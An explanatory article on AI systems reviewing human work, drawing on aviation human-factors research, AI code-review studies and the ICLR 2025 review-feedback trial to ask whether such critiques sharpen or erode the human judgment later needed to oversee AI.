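# When AI reviews human work: deference, independent judgment and the later oversight of AI

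## What it means for AI to review human work

In inverted oversight, an artificial intelligence (AI) system checks a person's work. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person checks the AI system's work for mistakes. For example, a programmer might submit a change to a program and get comments from a language model. An AI system might also give a student notes on an essay, list objections to a scientist's manuscript, or warn a doctor that a planned treatment does not fit the symptoms on record. An AI system in this role is an AI critic. It comments on the work or flags problems in it, and the person normally decides what to do about them.

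AI review of human work matters for AI safety because organizations often rely on the people being reviewed to catch the mistakes of AI systems. A programmer who gets comments from an AI critic in the morning may review AI-written code in the afternoon. That review benefits if the comments have made the programmer better at spotting faults, but it may suffer if the programmer has come to depend on them.

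The idea of machines checking human work is older than language models. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum on airliner cockpits, Wiener and Curry (1980) distinguished automating flying from automating monitoring. The pilot monitors the computer when a machine flies the aircraft, but when a machine checks for mistakes, "the computer is monitoring the operator". Their best example of automated monitoring was the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft approaches the ground dangerously. Crashes into terrain fell dramatically after the US Congress mandated the device in 1974, although pilots complained about its frequent false alarms. Much of the vocabulary for inverted oversight comes from this field, human factors, which studies how people work with machines.

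### The loop

When AI reviews human work, a person has already written a draft and formed a view of the problem, such as what the argument is, how the function should behave, or what is wrong with the patient. The draft records that view, which makes it possible to measure later how much the AI's criticism changed the person's view.

The AI critic then receives the draft and returns comments. Some will be right and some wrong, and the critic may miss a real problem. It may also repeat a mistake from another source. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to audit program code for security holes and gave them notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some of the notes were false. A false note that a safety check existed lowered the models' detection of real holes by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the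 same operations. A false note that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. A programmer relying on such a critic could get no warning about a real hole.

Next the person accepts, adapts or rejects each comment. An author who adapts a comment may agree that a paragraph is confusing but fix it differently than the critic proposed. This freedom probably makes people more willing to use criticism. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, though this result applies only loosely to comments on a person's own writing. The adoption rate, the share of an AI critic's comments that lead to a change in the work, usually counts both accepted and adapted comments.

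Finally, the work goes out under the person's name, which may make them more careful but doesn't guarantee that they checked the comments. In a flight-simulation study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But this link appeared only in a later analysis of what pilots reported about themselves, and the researchers' own attempt to impose accountability had no significant effect. It may be that careful people feel more accountable, not that accountability makes people careful.

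### Criticizing, rewriting and overruling

Studies of AI feedback often mix three roles. One is criticism, in which the AI system points out a problem and leaves the author to fix it. An author who reads that a sample is too small for the conclusion has to understand the objection, at least roughly, before acting on it.

An AI system that rewrites work returns new text or code. The author then has two versions to compare, and can accept the new one with a click, without learning what was wrong with the old one. The author can also accept unwanted changes along with the needed ones. An adoption rate of 60 percent therefore means something different for rewrites than for objections.

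Some AI systems can overrule a person's decision whether or not the person agrees. For example, prescribing software may block an order, or an electronic system may reverse an official's call. Because the person has no comment to accept or reject, researchers cannot measure how often people choose to follow the system. They can still study how people behave when they know a machine may reverse their decisions.

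These distinctions were already a design problem in the cockpit. Wiener and Curry asked whether an automatic system should make a change and then inform the operator, or wait for the operator's acknowledgment, and whether it should give its reasons. They described an accident involving a device that acted by itself. Engineers had installed it to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine, and it was designed to feather the propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the air, when an engine lost power. Shortly after an airliner left Los Angeles in 1979, the device feathered the propeller on the right engine, which had lost no power, because a hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was working, and the aircraft ditched in the Pacific with loss of life.

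Bainbridge (1983) makes a milder recommendation in *Ironies of Automation*, a classic short paper on industrial control rooms. She describes machines that counteract human error, from simple interlocks, which physically prevent an action, to complex computation. Unless the order of steps matters, she prefers checking the effects of an action to checking the steps, because a check on effects makes no assumption about the person's strategy. Similarly, a critic reviewing an essay or a program can object to a wrong result without objecting every time the author's method differs from its own.

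### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists studying cockpit automation developed the concept in the 1990s and divided the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. When AI reviews human work, a person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong criticism, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the AI did not flag it.

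Following a machine that turns out to be wrong is not always poor judgment. In a 1976 accident at Denver that resembles an error of commission, a stall warning shook a jet's control column during takeoff, although the jet's airspeed and attitude were normal. The crew aborted the takeoff, and the jet ran off the end of the runway. Wiener and Curry thought that the pilots, with a split second to decide, probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real.

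The clearest measurements come from *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, in which Skitka had 80 undergraduates perform a simulated flight task in a laboratory. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when particular events occurred. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. This group knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of these directives.

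Participants with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. They relied on it too heavily on particular occasions, but they also underestimated how good it was, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a second crew member, telling students to verify every directive, or displaying the word "Verify" on the screen reduced neither kind of error. Explaining errors of commission and omission in advance reduced the number of wrong directives students followed from 3.84 of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but left omissions unchanged. Omissions were harder to reduce, perhaps because a wrong directive at least gives people something to check. However, the task was fast and artificial, and an author with a week to revise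 a manuscript has far more opportunity to look again.

People also err by trusting machines too little. In 1978 a captain approaching Rochester, New York, continued his landing despite three ground-proximity alerts, crossed the runway threshold 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end. Psychologists call one version of this problem algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice even when it is right. Observers had noted since the 1950s that experts distrusted statistical formulas, but Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the phenomenon and tested a cause in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015).

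Participants in five studies forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done in their degree, and then chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study. Yet participants who had watched it perform, and so had seen it make some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Watching a person make larger mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose that person's forecasts.

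Not everyone starts out averse to algorithms, though. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in several experiments that people gave more weight to identical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. They also pointed out that Dietvorst's participants mostly preferred the model when they had not seen it perform. If the same holds for AI critics, the first few wrong comments could matter a great deal, since authors know their own work well and are likely to notice an objection that misreads it.

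Anchoring occurs when the first judgment people see influences where they look and what they conclude. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in the 1970s, and human-factors researchers later applied the concept to automated advice. The usual worry is that people see the machine's answer first. In inverted oversight, the author writes a draft first and may anchor on that instead. The AI's comments can still influence how the author rereads the draft. An author who receives twelve remarks about wording will probably reread for wording, and may never reexamine the flawed argument.

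### Measuring how far people follow criticism

When judgments are numbers, psychologists measure the influence of advice with a simple fraction, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a reviewer scores a scientific paper 4, an AI system suggests 7, and the reviewer settles on 6. The reviewer moved two of the three points toward the AI's score, so the weight given to the advice is 2/3. The weight is 0 if the reviewer keeps the original score and 1 if the reviewer adopts the AI's score.

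Logg and colleagues used this measure in an experiment with 202 people who estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and estimated again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among people told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from other people. The 0.30 is typical of earlier studies, which found that people move about 30 to 35 percent of the way toward advice. Moving about halfway toward advice from one randomly chosen person would generally be more accurate, so people who have already made a judgment tend to give other people's judgments too little weight.

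The measure needs a record of the first judgment, is undefined when the advice matches that judgment, and does not apply to a comment such as "this paragraph contradicts the introduction". It also does not show why a reviewer's judgment changed. The reviewer who went from 4 to 6 may have reread the paper and found merits that were easy to miss, or may have given way. Only giving way counts as deference, which here means adopting the AI critic's judgment without checking it independently, whether or not that judgment is right.

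For written comments, studies usually resort to measuring the share that authors accept. That share alone is a weak measure of deference. Suppose an AI critic makes 100 criticisms, 80 correct and 20 wrong. An author decides correctly by accepting a correct criticism or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Correct ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
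| Author A | 70 | 5 | 75 | 85 |
| Author B | 60 | 15 | 75 | 65 |
| Author who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

Authors A and B each received 100 criticisms, 80 of them correct, and each accepted 75, but Author A made 20 more right decisions. Author B accepted three quarters of the correct criticisms and three quarters of the wrong ones, which is no better than choosing 75 at random would do on average. Author A accepted seven in eight of the correct ones but only one in four of the wrong ones, which is much closer to appropriate reliance, meaning accepting correct criticisms and rejecting wrong ones. An author who accepts 75 of these criticisms could make anywhere from 55 to 95 right decisions.

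The author who accepts everything does better than Author B. When an AI critic is mostly right and the author cannot tell its good comments from its bad ones, accepting every comment is the better policy, at least if all mistakes are equally bad. Results like Author B's seem to be common. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of research on human–AI collaboration, reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgment and decision tasks, but that the combination brings gains in creating content. Inverted oversight involves both kinds of task, since the person creates the draft and then judges the comments on it.

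Even this fuller table does not show who deferred. An author who checks a correct criticism and accepts it is recorded the same way as one who accepts it unread. The difference shows mainly when the critic is wrong, which is why Skitka planted false directives. The table also leaves out errors of omission, because nobody can accept or reject a comment that the critic never made. To count those errors, researchers need their own list of the problems in the work.

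### Two opposed expectations

Some people expect authors to keep their own judgment when criticism comes after the work is done, because they have already thought through the problem and reached a view against which they can check a bad comment. Liu and Gao, summarizing earlier research, support this with the finding that asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces over-reliance. People also typically give advice little weight, which fits the same view. If this view is right, authors are more likely to ignore criticism that would have improved their work than to accept bad criticism. They also keep practising. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on its effectiveness, and authors get both when they write a draft and then learn what was wrong with it.

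The opposite expectation is that an AI critic erodes people's judgment because they come to rely on being corrected. The concern is greater after many rounds of comments than after the first, because by then the author knows that a check will follow. Wiener and Curry asked when operators start to treat a warning system as the primary safeguard rather than as a backup. A writer who stops rereading drafts because they expect the AI critic to find the mistakes is treating the critic as the primary safeguard.

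The underlying fear is deskilling, which means losing a skill because a machine's help reduced one's practice of it. The early evidence from aviation was informal. Flight trainers told Wiener and Curry that they had noticed skill losses among pilots who used automatic equipment extensively, and one training manager had doubled the route training of copilots moving from a highly automated jet to an older one. At that point, no accident report had cited such a loss as a cause. Many crews had begun to switch off the autopilot regularly to maintain their skills.

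Bainbridge made the general argument that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking the problem through. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from manual work, which later generations would not have. She also saw an irony in asking a person to monitor a computer that engineers had installed because it made better decisions than the person could. An author faces a similar difficulty with an AI critic that knows the subject better than the author does.

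Her argument applies only in part, because her operators had stopped doing the task and the author has not. But the author may stop looking for faults, and overseeing AI requires that skill. Much therefore depends on the first draft. If people keep drafting and rereading as carefully as they did before they had the critic, their commitment to a view can protect them each time, but they have less of a view to defend if they hand in rougher work because a check will follow. An experiment lasting one afternoon can hardly distinguish these possibilities. A study would need to collect drafts over months, before the critic comments on them, and then have the same people work without the critic for a period.

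## Programmers and AI code review

Software projects record each comment on a piece of code and each change that followed, so researchers can study on a large scale how programmers respond to AI criticism. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a proposal showing which lines the change adds and removes. Colleagues comment on it, the author revises it, and someone merges the result into the program. This code review is meant to find bugs, but *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) summarizes earlier field studies which found that it also makes code easier to maintain, spreads knowledge through a team and keeps its members aware of each other's work.

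### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewers are short scripts. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined 16 of them on the code-sharing platform GitHub. The most popular one normally starts when someone opens or updates a pull request. It compares the new code with the old, sends the changes in each file to a language model, and posts the model's answer as a comment. The prompt is only a request for a brief review with any bug risks and suggestions. The model's comments were often vague, and it frequently replied that it could not suggest more without further context. A competing tool used a prompt of more than 400 words, with an instruction to avoid generalities, and attached each comment to the lines it concerned.

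Newer AI reviewers gather much more context. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeRabbit, which copies the whole project, maps how its parts depend on one another, runs more than 25 conventional code-checking programs and consults past bug reports. It also stores developers' feedback for use in later reviews. Such tools are now common. According to *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (GitHub, March 2026), GitHub's own AI reviewer accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, and over 12,000 organizations ran it automatically on every pull request.

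AI reviewers do only part of what human reviewers do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. More than 95 percent of the AI comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. When people reviewed other people's code, they used 31 percent of their comments to try to understand the change, often by asking why the programmer had made it. AI reviewers also named a weakness and proposed a fix in the same comment 88 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for human reviewers. A programmer has to explain the code to answer a question, but can apply a suggested fix without thinking much about the fix or the weakness it addresses.

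### An experiment with 29 developers

The main controlled experiment on AI code review is partly out of date because it used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. They modelled the issues on an earlier finding that about three quarters of the problems reviewers catch affect how easily people can understand and extend the code, while the rest affect what it does. One planted bug made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

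The developers produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. Depending on the condition, they started from scratch, from a review by GPT-4, or from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was machine-generated. The developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

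| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, participants kept 89 percent of the issues in a GPT-4 review, or about 81 percent when the issues from all the reviews are pooled. Many of GPT-4's comments were correct, if minor, so keeping them may not have been deference. Two outside developers rated the additional issues that GPT-4 found at 1.6 on a three-point severity scale, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. Participants also seem to have checked what they read. Those who received the complete list spent an average of 17 minutes reading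 and writing comments, while those who wrote reviews from scratch spent 12. The AI reviews saved no time, although the differences in total time were not statistically significant.

More worryingly, participants added few issues to those GPT-4 had found. GPT-4's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted issues on average, and participants who started from them reached 50 percent. They would have reached about 71 percent if they had found half of the remaining issues, which is the rate the unaided group managed overall. The remaining issues may have been harder to find, but the line counts suggest that participants also focused on the code GPT-4 had commented on. Each GPT-4-assisted review covered about as many lines as an unaided one, but the assisted reviewers tended to cover the same lines as each other. A team that asks several people to review a change in the hope that each will notice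 something different would lose some of that benefit.

The AI review had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on people's odds of finding a planted issue, so the experiment does not show that it made them miss more issues than they would have alone. With so few reviews, however, the data are compatible with anything from about half the odds to about double.

The participants were also reviewing other people's code, so this was not strictly inverted oversight. The AI system had not criticized their own work and, unlike the code's authors, they saw its comments before forming their own view. Tufano and colleagues recommended that human reviewers inspect the code before consulting the AI review.

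Developers may not choose that order themselves. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar review two real pull requests. For one, an AI assistant gave its review at the start, and for the other it only answered questions. The developers generally preferred getting the AI review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. But one worried about being "a bit colored" by the assistant's list and missing something else. This developer suggested looking for issues alone before asking the assistant whether there were any more.

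### What authors do with comments on their own code

Three studies of public GitHub projects come closer to inverted oversight. In 154,469 of the conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected, an AI system reviewed code submitted by a person. Lin and colleagues gathered 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to, from 239 projects. Sun and colleagues compared 4,486 comments by four AI reviewers with 1,166 human comments from the same 51 projects and periods. Each team counted adoption differently.

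| Study | What counted as adoption | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The author merged code close to the exact replacement suggested | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | A related change followed with no further exchange between person and AI | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% | not measured |
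| Sun and colleagues | A later change dealt with at least part of a specific comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60.0% |

The adoption rates of 16.6 percent for AI suggestions and 56.5 percent for human ones cover only comments with replacement code in a special block that the code's author can apply directly. AI reviewers included such a block in 57 percent of their conversations and human reviewers in 21 percent. Human reviewers probably write out a replacement mostly when the fix is small and they are sure of it, which would raise their adoption rate. The measure also counts a suggestion as not adopted when the author accepts the criticism but fixes the problem differently. This explained 24 percent of a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a response. Across all conversations, the gap between human and AI reviewers is 23 percentage points rather than 40.

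Even so, a substantial gap in adoption remains, and differences in subject matter do not explain it. Programmers adopted 59 percent of human suggestions for improving code and 17 percent of AI ones. For suggestions about defects, they adopted 54 percent of human ones and 17 percent of AI ones, although the human figure is based on only 616 suggestions.

The CodeRabbit figure of 36.4 percent is harder to interpret because it covers only comments that received a reply. Lin and colleagues started with 332,693 comments, and more than nine in ten got no reply. Programmers may not reply because they made the suggested change, or because they never read the comment. About 3 percent of all the comments had a reply accepting the suggestion. If programmers also adopted every suggestion they didn't answer, the true adoption rate would be about 94 percent.

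The reasons developers gave in those responses are still useful. Developers rejected 56.3 percent of the comments they answered, and in 58 percent of these rejections they considered the comment invalid, usually because the supposed problem did not exist. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page could keep loading data forever, and the developer explained that the server decided when to stop. In the other 42 percent, the comment was reasonable but clashed with what the developer wanted. One developer, for example, declined to add error handling to a prototype. A language model sorted most of the replies into these categories, and nobody independently checked whether the developers were right, so some of the comments they called invalid may have identified real bugs that they refused to acknowledge.

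Sun and colleagues found that authors with at most 30 earlier contributions to a project acted on 16.1 percent of specific AI comments, while those with more than about a thousand acted on 3.3 percent. The rate for human comments also fell with experience, but proportionally less, from 80.1 to 60.7 percent. Newcomers may have deferred more, their code may have had more of the faults that an AI reviewer can find, or experienced authors may have dismissed good advice. The records don't show which comments were correct, so they can't be used to separate these explanations.

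The reasoning is sometimes visible in individual conversations. Sun and colleagues reproduce one in which an AI reviewer asked a developer with 186 earlier contributions to test that thinning out a data series preserved its exact start and end times. The developer replied that thinning drops points. The AI reviewer answered that the time range should still survive, and the developer agreed but pointed out that an exact comparison would fail because of rounding. The AI reviewer then proposed a test with a small tolerance, which the developer adopted. This is appropriate reliance, because the developer rejected the faulty part of the criticism and used the sound part. Such exchanges are rare. Zhong and colleagues found that about 85 percent of the conversations an AI reviewer started ended without follow-up discussion.

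### Company figures

Companies that use or sell AI reviewers tend to report higher rates. Atlassian, which makes software for programming teams, found that developers on its internal projects resolved between 36 and 43 percent of its AI reviewer's comments about readability, bugs and maintainability. They resolved fewer comments about design, which often call for broader changes. Alenezi cites a rate of 73.8 percent from the appliance maker Beko. Google's much lower figure, 7.5 percent, is the share of all reviewers' comments that programmers addressed by applying an edit a machine-learning model had suggested, so it does not measure the same thing.

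A review comment can be counted as resolved while the problem remains in the code. Alenezi gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. After a reviewer points this out, the programmer only reformats the code, and the platform marks the comment as outdated because the line has changed. A later version rejects negative numbers but not zero. Another fixes the problem completely, but a change elsewhere in the program brings it back. In simulated histories of 441 such problems, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9 percent of the cases where the problem was still present. The simulation does not show how often this happens in real projects, but it gives a reason not to treat the company figures as counts of bugs fixed.

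The figures also leave unclear whether developers check the AI's comments. GitHub judges the accuracy of its AI reviewer partly by developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and by whether they resolve the issues it flags before merging. Like acceptance rates in general, these signals do not distinguish developers who checked a comment from those who simply complied. A low share of findings marked as incorrect could likewise mean that the AI reviewer is rarely wrong or that developers rarely check.

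### Why the laboratory and the field differ

Developers in the experiment kept 89 percent of the AI's issues, while authors in public projects acted on a small fraction of AI comments. Participants in the experiment started with the AI's comments already in their review, so an issue stayed unless they deleted it, and nobody asked them to fix anything. An author on GitHub has to change working code, and a comment has no effect if the author does nothing. This difference in tasks probably explains much of why the experiment's figure is so high, but it cannot explain why authors act on human comments so much more often than on AI ones, since a change takes about as much work whoever asks for it. Effort also does not explain why authors left five in six AI suggestions unused when the replacement code was already written.

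The quality of the comments better explains the gap between AI and human reviewers. In Sun and colleagues' data, 40 percent of the comments from the most popular AI reviewer contained no specific suggestion, compared with 20 percent of human ones. Zhong and colleagues sampled AI suggestions that were not adopted, and the most common problem, at 29 percent, was that the suggested code was wrong or would break the program. Poor comments can also make developers less receptive to good ones. A WirelessCar developer said of automated checks that if they are not good enough, "you stop reading them", and a developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) expected people to ignore a review bot because its first versions had been so noisy.

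A small trial at the telecommunications company Ericsson showed the same pattern. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, asked nine experienced developers to use an AI reviewer in their daily work for 15 days. Four said it saved them time. Developers complained that it merely explained the code, focused on irrelevant areas or got facts wrong, and two used it only once. The tool relied on small open models that were already old.

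Sun and colleagues found that code authors acted on 12.8 percent of the most popular AI reviewer's specific comments when a developer had to request the review, and 6.8 percent when it ran automatically. This fits the idea that noise puts authors off, but the comparison includes only 86 requested comments, and people may ask for a review when they already suspect a problem.

Better models raise adoption, but they do not explain why adoption was lower in the field than in the laboratory. The laboratory experiment used GPT-4, and many of the AI reviewers in the later field data ran on newer models, so if only the model mattered, the field rates should have been higher. In the field data, developers acted on 5.5 percent of specific comments from the most popular AI reviewer when it used GPT-3.5, and on 16.4 percent when it used GPT-4. The proportion of answered CodeRabbit comments that developers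 accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. None of these records extends beyond November 2025, and adoption is probably higher with the much stronger models of late 2026.

The tasks differed as well. The programs in the experiment were at most 528 lines long, needed no specialist knowledge and were unfamiliar to their reviewers. Real projects have conventions and compromises that their developers know but an AI reviewer may not. Developers adopted 76 percent of the human suggestions that passed on this kind of knowledge, such as the new name of a part of the program, a higher rate than for any other kind of human suggestion. Lin and colleagues found that as the share of rejections due to invalid comments fell, the share due to clashes with developers' intentions and habits rose. More capable models may therefore make fewer technical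 mistakes but still miss what a team is trying to do.

Authors may also discount AI comments simply because they come from an AI. A fair test would show authors identical comments under a human name and an AI name, as Logg and colleagues did with estimates of a person's weight. The GitHub records can't provide this test because AI and human reviewers write different comments.

### The missing test

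To measure how far programmers defer to AI, researchers would need to include some AI comments they know to be wrong, as Skitka did with false directives in the flight task. No published study of code review appears to have done so. Tufano and colleagues tested a review in which every comment was right. Participants kept practically all of it, which was the correct decision, so the result is little evidence of what they would have done with an equally plausible but false review.

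The field data are only a partial substitute. Developers dismissed as invalid about a third of the CodeRabbit comments they answered, so at least some of them check the comments. But the developers who reply may be the most careful ones, and nobody knows how many wrong comments the others accepted without replying. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how one such mistake could spread through a system of several AI agents. An agent links a minor change to the wrong bug report, and the change's author approves the link without checking it. Later agents then summarize the change in terms of the wrong problem and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

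In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, from November 2026, 46 percent of developers worried that relying too much on AI would make review shallower. Respondents gave practical advice for the other severe problems they reported with AI review, such as imprecise and badly presented comments, but none for this one.

Human review seems to have become less thorough, though not necessarily because of AI reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people still reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests not attributed to AI, roughly the same share as in early 2024, but by June 2026 they were writing less than half as many comments per thousand changed lines. They may be leaving routine remarks to AI reviewers, or they may have less time for each change because AI tools produce so much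 more code to review. None of these studies measured whether programmers check their own code less carefully before submitting it because they expect an AI reviewer to catch mistakes.

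## Peer reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews

Peer reviewers oversee other people's work. Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, they look for errors, judge whether the evidence supports the claims, and recommend accepting or rejecting it. A person checking an AI system's research would need much the same skills. AI feedback on a peer review is feedback on someone's oversight, so this case is more relevant to the oversight of AI than code review is.

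The main experiment took place in late 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Zou noted in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, the announcement of the experiment, that submissions had grown by 47 percent in one year and 61 percent in the next. The organizers worried that overloaded reviewers were writing worse reviews. Authors at such conferences often complained of short, vague criticisms, such as a bare statement that the work was not novel.

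### How the feedback system worked

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe the system, which they called the Review Feedback Agent. It read each review together with the paper and looked for three kinds of comment:

- Vague comments. If a reviewer wrote that some results seemed brittle, the agent would ask why, and what the authors could do about it.
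- Misunderstandings. If a reviewer asked for something the paper already contained, the agent would quote the passage and ask whether it answered the question.
- Unprofessional remarks. If a reviewer called a paper embarrassing and its authors unfit for research, the agent would ask the reviewer to keep to the content.

Five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the feedback. Two "actors" each drafted a list, and an "aggregator" merged the lists. A "critic" then corrected mistakes and deleted trivial points, and a "formatter" paired each remaining point with the review comment it concerned. The designers wanted to avoid the noise that leads programmers to ignore AI code reviewers, so they instructed the models not to nitpick or annoy reviewers.

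The system then ran four automated reliability tests, which also used language models. The feedback had to suggest an improvement rather than just praise the reviewer, address the reviewer rather than the paper's authors, do more than repeat the comment, and follow the right format. If the feedback failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it posted nothing. The critic, not these tests, checked whether the feedback was true, and it had to confirm that any quotation appeared word for word in the paper. The agent could point out a misunderstanding only when it was certain, so it rarely did. The vast majority of its feedback concerned vagueness.

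The agent had little power over the verdict on a paper. It did not receive the reviewer's scores, and its designers meant it to improve the comments already in a review, not to add new ideas. Its feedback arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, and only the reviewer and the program chairs, who run the conference, could see it. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

### The randomized trial

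Before reviewing began, the organizers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. Of the 44,831 reviews, 22,467 were in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The agent posted feedback on 18,946 of the reviews in the feedback group. It found nothing to improve in another 2,692, and its feedback for the remaining 829 failed the reliability tests.

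Reviewers updated 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4 percent of those in the control group, not counting typo fixes or changes to the score alone. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first figure excludes reviews that the agent considered good already, but the control group includes similar ones. Even if reviewers updated none of the excluded reviews, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4 percent, so assignment to feedback raised the share of updated reviews by at least about 13 percentage points.

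Thakkar and colleagues report that reviews in the feedback group grew by an average of 21 words before the authors saw them, 14 more than control reviews, which grew by 7. The feedback group's average includes the large majority of reviews that nobody updated. Updated reviews grew by 80 words, while those that received feedback but were not updated grew by 2.

Only the 14-word figure measures the feedback's effect, because reviews were randomly assigned to receive it. Reviewers chose whether to update, and some would have done so anyway. If nearly all the growth in the control group came from the 9.4 percent who updated, they added roughly 75 words each without AI feedback. The agent may therefore have persuaded more reviewers to revise without making each revision much longer.

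Reviewers incorporated an estimated 12,222 of the agent's suggestions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced this estimate by comparing the earlier and later versions of each review, and its labels matched human labels on 92 percent of a test set of 222 suggestions. Reviewers who updated their reviews adopted about two thirds of the suggestions they had received, but across all 69,836 suggestions the adoption rate was between 17 and 18 percent.

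Two AI researchers compared the quality of 100 reviews before and after the update, without knowing which version was which. They preferred the updated version 89 percent of the time. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, present this as an improvement in 89 percent of cases, but the sample included only updated reviews whose writers had received three or four suggestions and incorporated more than 60 percent of them. Length may also have influenced the raters. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, describe a randomized trial at another machine-learning conference in which evaluators rated reviews more highly when they had been padded with uninformative text.

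After the reviews went out, authors could answer them in a rebuttal, and reviewers could reply and change their scores. The trial showed small effects at this stage too.

| | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who changed a score before authors saw the review | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Length of authors' rebuttals (mean words) | 807 | 855 |
| Length of reviewers' replies (mean words) | 110 | 116 |
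| Reviewers who changed a score during the rebuttal period | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals and replies as a sign of greater engagement, though longer reviews also give authors more to answer. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups in either period. Acceptance rates also did not differ significantly between papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and papers with none. The agent seems to have changed how reviewers explained their verdicts much more than the verdicts themselves, as its designers intended. Still, slightly more reviewers changed a score, perhaps because returning to the review made them reconsider.

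### What an updated review does not reveal

A reviewer's update can involve a lot of independent thought or almost none, as examples from the trial show. One reviewer had complained that a paper relied on a strong mathematical assumption, and the agent asked why that was a problem. The reviewer then cited earlier work that didn't need the assumption and explained what the authors could learn from it. Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. When the agent pointed to results for one Llama model in the paper, the reviewer asked about a newer version and a particular dataset instead.

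The third reviewer had criticized a paper for testing its method on only one kind of visual task. The agent suggested two sample questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The questions were sensible, and the reviewer may have considered them carefully, but nothing in the text shows this. They also show how small the difference can be between improving a reviewer's idea and supplying a new one. All three reviews count as updated.

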